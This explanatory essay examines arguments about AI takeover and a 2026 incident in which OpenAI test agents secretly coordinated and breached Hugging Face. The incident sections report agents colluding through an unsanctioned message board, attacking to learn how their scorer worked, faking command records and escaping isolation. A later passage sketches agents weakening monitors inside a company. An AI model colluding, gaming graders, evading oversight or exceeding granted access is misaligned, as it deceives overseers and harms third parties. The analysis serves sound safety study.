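
In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could reach superhuman ability at every task people want done, but doubts that any single agent needs all of that ability. He describes a world of AI services in which one translates, another designs machines, and others develop new services when people ask for them. The collection as a whole then has general ability, and people direct it by choosing what to request.

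The services can have extensive knowledge. A translation service with a lot of chemistry knowledge will translate chemistry papers better, but its task is still translation. AI development could also speed up enormously as services automate more of the research, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler argues that a single all-purpose agent would offer no compelling value beyond what the services could provide.

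Companies have followed this plan only in part. They divide work into separate tasks with limited budgets, but they assign those tasks to copies of the same general model, so the limits don't reduce what the model is able to do. Cotra leaves Drexler's picture out of her scenario for simplicity, although she too expects more specialisation in reality than in the scenario.

The plan is safe only if the services don't work together against the people using them. Drexler argues that collusion between advanced systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, though some conditions make colluding easier. He acknowledges that AI services bring "ample risks", since they could help bad actors or make it easier to build a dangerous agent. He calls for more study of how to prevent a collection of services from behaving like such an agent.

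### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its surroundings. They argue that a capable system has only as much power as people let it have, so they want policy to focus on keeping capability from turning into power, through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

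They expect commercial pressure to help. A company that lets an unreliable system make important decisions bears the losses from its mistakes, so companies usually try systems on less critical work first. Adoption is slow in areas where errors are dangerous, which gives people time to find problems. People also become more capable as their tools, including AI, improve.

This fits most of the economy well. A model that gives excellent medical advice can't prescribe anything until a hospital lets it, and a model that writes excellent legal arguments has no authority to decide cases. Computer security is different, because a system that can break into software can take access that nobody granted. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is an example. But access to a company's servers is still far from control over a country, whose government can disconnect machines, arrest accomplices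 and change the law.

### Grace on goals and the size of the advantage

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether advanced systems will pursue goals as relentlessly as the argument for takeover requires. She describes a range from an ordinary thermostat to a system that rebuilds the house, buys research and founds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Most useful systems could stay well short of that extreme. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable, for example, might forecast sales and plan strategy without ever considering how to manipulate everybody's brains.

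Customers may prefer AI systems that predictably follow the rules, just as employers often choose people who do so over people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Many goals are also short-term. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't leave the board to raise money for better training.

Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Image models trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose, and a system that learned human values equally well might be close enough to avoid disaster. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share people's values, because such a system could have almost any goal.

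Her other main doubt is about how large an advantage greater intelligence would give an AI system. People dominate the planet mostly by sharing and accumulating knowledge, not through individual cleverness. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. A system somewhat smarter than one person would therefore be unlikely to outdo a whole society. Some tasks may also leave little room for improvement. For example, even a brilliant system might not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

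This counts heavily against stories in which one slightly superhuman machine quickly takes over. It is less reassuring about large numbers of systems, because a developer can run many thousands of copies of a model, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. If cooperation is the main source of human power, the risk of a takeover depends heavily on whether AI systems cooperate with each other.

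### Takeover without a general system

A system with one dangerous skill could do terrible damage, but it would struggle to hold on to power. After a cyberattack, people would disconnect networks, restore backups and change their plans. To stay in control, the attacker would have to deal with each response, including ones nobody had tried before. This takes broad ability, though several specialised systems could supply it together if something coordinated them.

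People might also give up control gradually. Governments and companies could hand decisions to specialised systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could run the economy without them. No system would need general ability, or even a plan. This would count as a takeover only if people wanted control back and could not get it. If a dictator used narrow AI tools to seize a country, it would not be an AI takeover, because a person would be in charge.

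### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test in which models try to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents used a shared software service as an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents got into parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

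The attack grew out of cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way, so many agents had impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automatic scorer would check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early reports gave a simpler explanation. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the agents were looking for answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

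Besides sharing tips, the agents divided up work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Together, the agents reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, and at least one refused. Those that joined recognised in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical.

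This seems to weaken Drexler's claim that collusion is easy to disrupt, since agents with separate, bounded tasks began cooperating within hours. But about 95% of the agents ran on the same model, and copies of one model should find it easier to cooperate than systems from different developers. The agents also behaved less like Grace's thermostat than she might have hoped, because they kept finding strange new ways to reach a goal. However, the goal was short-term, as she would expect.

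Training may have encouraged this coordination, although nobody asked for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared more than two months earlier. The model behind most of the attack was trained while agents were already leaving each other messages, and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The breach is therefore good evidence that developers can produce dangerous behaviour by accident, but weaker evidence that such behaviour can arise without relevant training.

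Some of what happened matched Cotra's fourth step. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked records of commands. The fakes they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Cotra's fifth step did not happen. The motives Wijk and colleagues describe were to pass the test and help other agents, not to gain power over people.

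That conclusion has limits. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Because there was so much material, the investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read it. They can't rule out that it misled them.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the main model was a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The company says its product safeguards would have detected the attack. Even so, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

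Anthropic was also affected. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an article by a manager at a security firm, describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. It distinguishes cases where models broke through their isolation from cases where a configuration error had left a route open and the models had been told that everything was simulated. In the second kind of case, a model may have accessed real systems only because it had been told they were simulated, so its behaviour reveals less about its goals.

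### Taking a faulty system offline

Siegel has argued that people can take a faulty AI system offline. OpenAI's account of the weeks around the breach tests that claim.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | Agents overload the shared service until it fails. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, and takes it offline. |
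| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its security tests. |
| July 8 | Agents find a new way to leave messages and reach the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to the breach and begins to contain it. |

Siegel is right that OpenAI could take the service offline, but that helped only if someone knew there was a reason to do it. Staff underestimated the first alarm, and incident responders did not grasp the significance of the message board when they restarted the tests. The attack had been over for almost a week when OpenAI detected the activity. It had faded partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

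The company then strengthened its security, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents escaped again in September and OpenAI then paused training again. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that the state filed in November. The state alleges that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. It also alleges that the company had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims, and losing control more than 80 times doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

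In these accounts, the main failures are late detection and slow decisions. A takeover would need a harder kind of failure, in which people try to switch the agents off and can't. One way this might happen is from inside an AI company. Agents could set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, weaken the systems that monitor them and influence the training of later models, while the company handed them more and more of its work. The July agents did not get nearly that far, but they took control of a shared internal service and worked for days without the company understanding what they were doing.

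### Official risk ratings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

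That assessment came five months before the breach of Hugging Face. The breach makes the warning about autonomy and loopholes more pressing, but it is consistent with the assessment because OpenAI regained control.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's earlier rating of "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in security tests. The company is judging its own product and gives no probabilities, so the direction of the change is more informative than the labels.

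The evidence behind the rating is mixed. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model getting around safety checks in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In those cases the model was trying to finish a user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own, and Anthropic found no long-term deception. But the model was among the best the company had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, the lack of observed deception is less reassuring.
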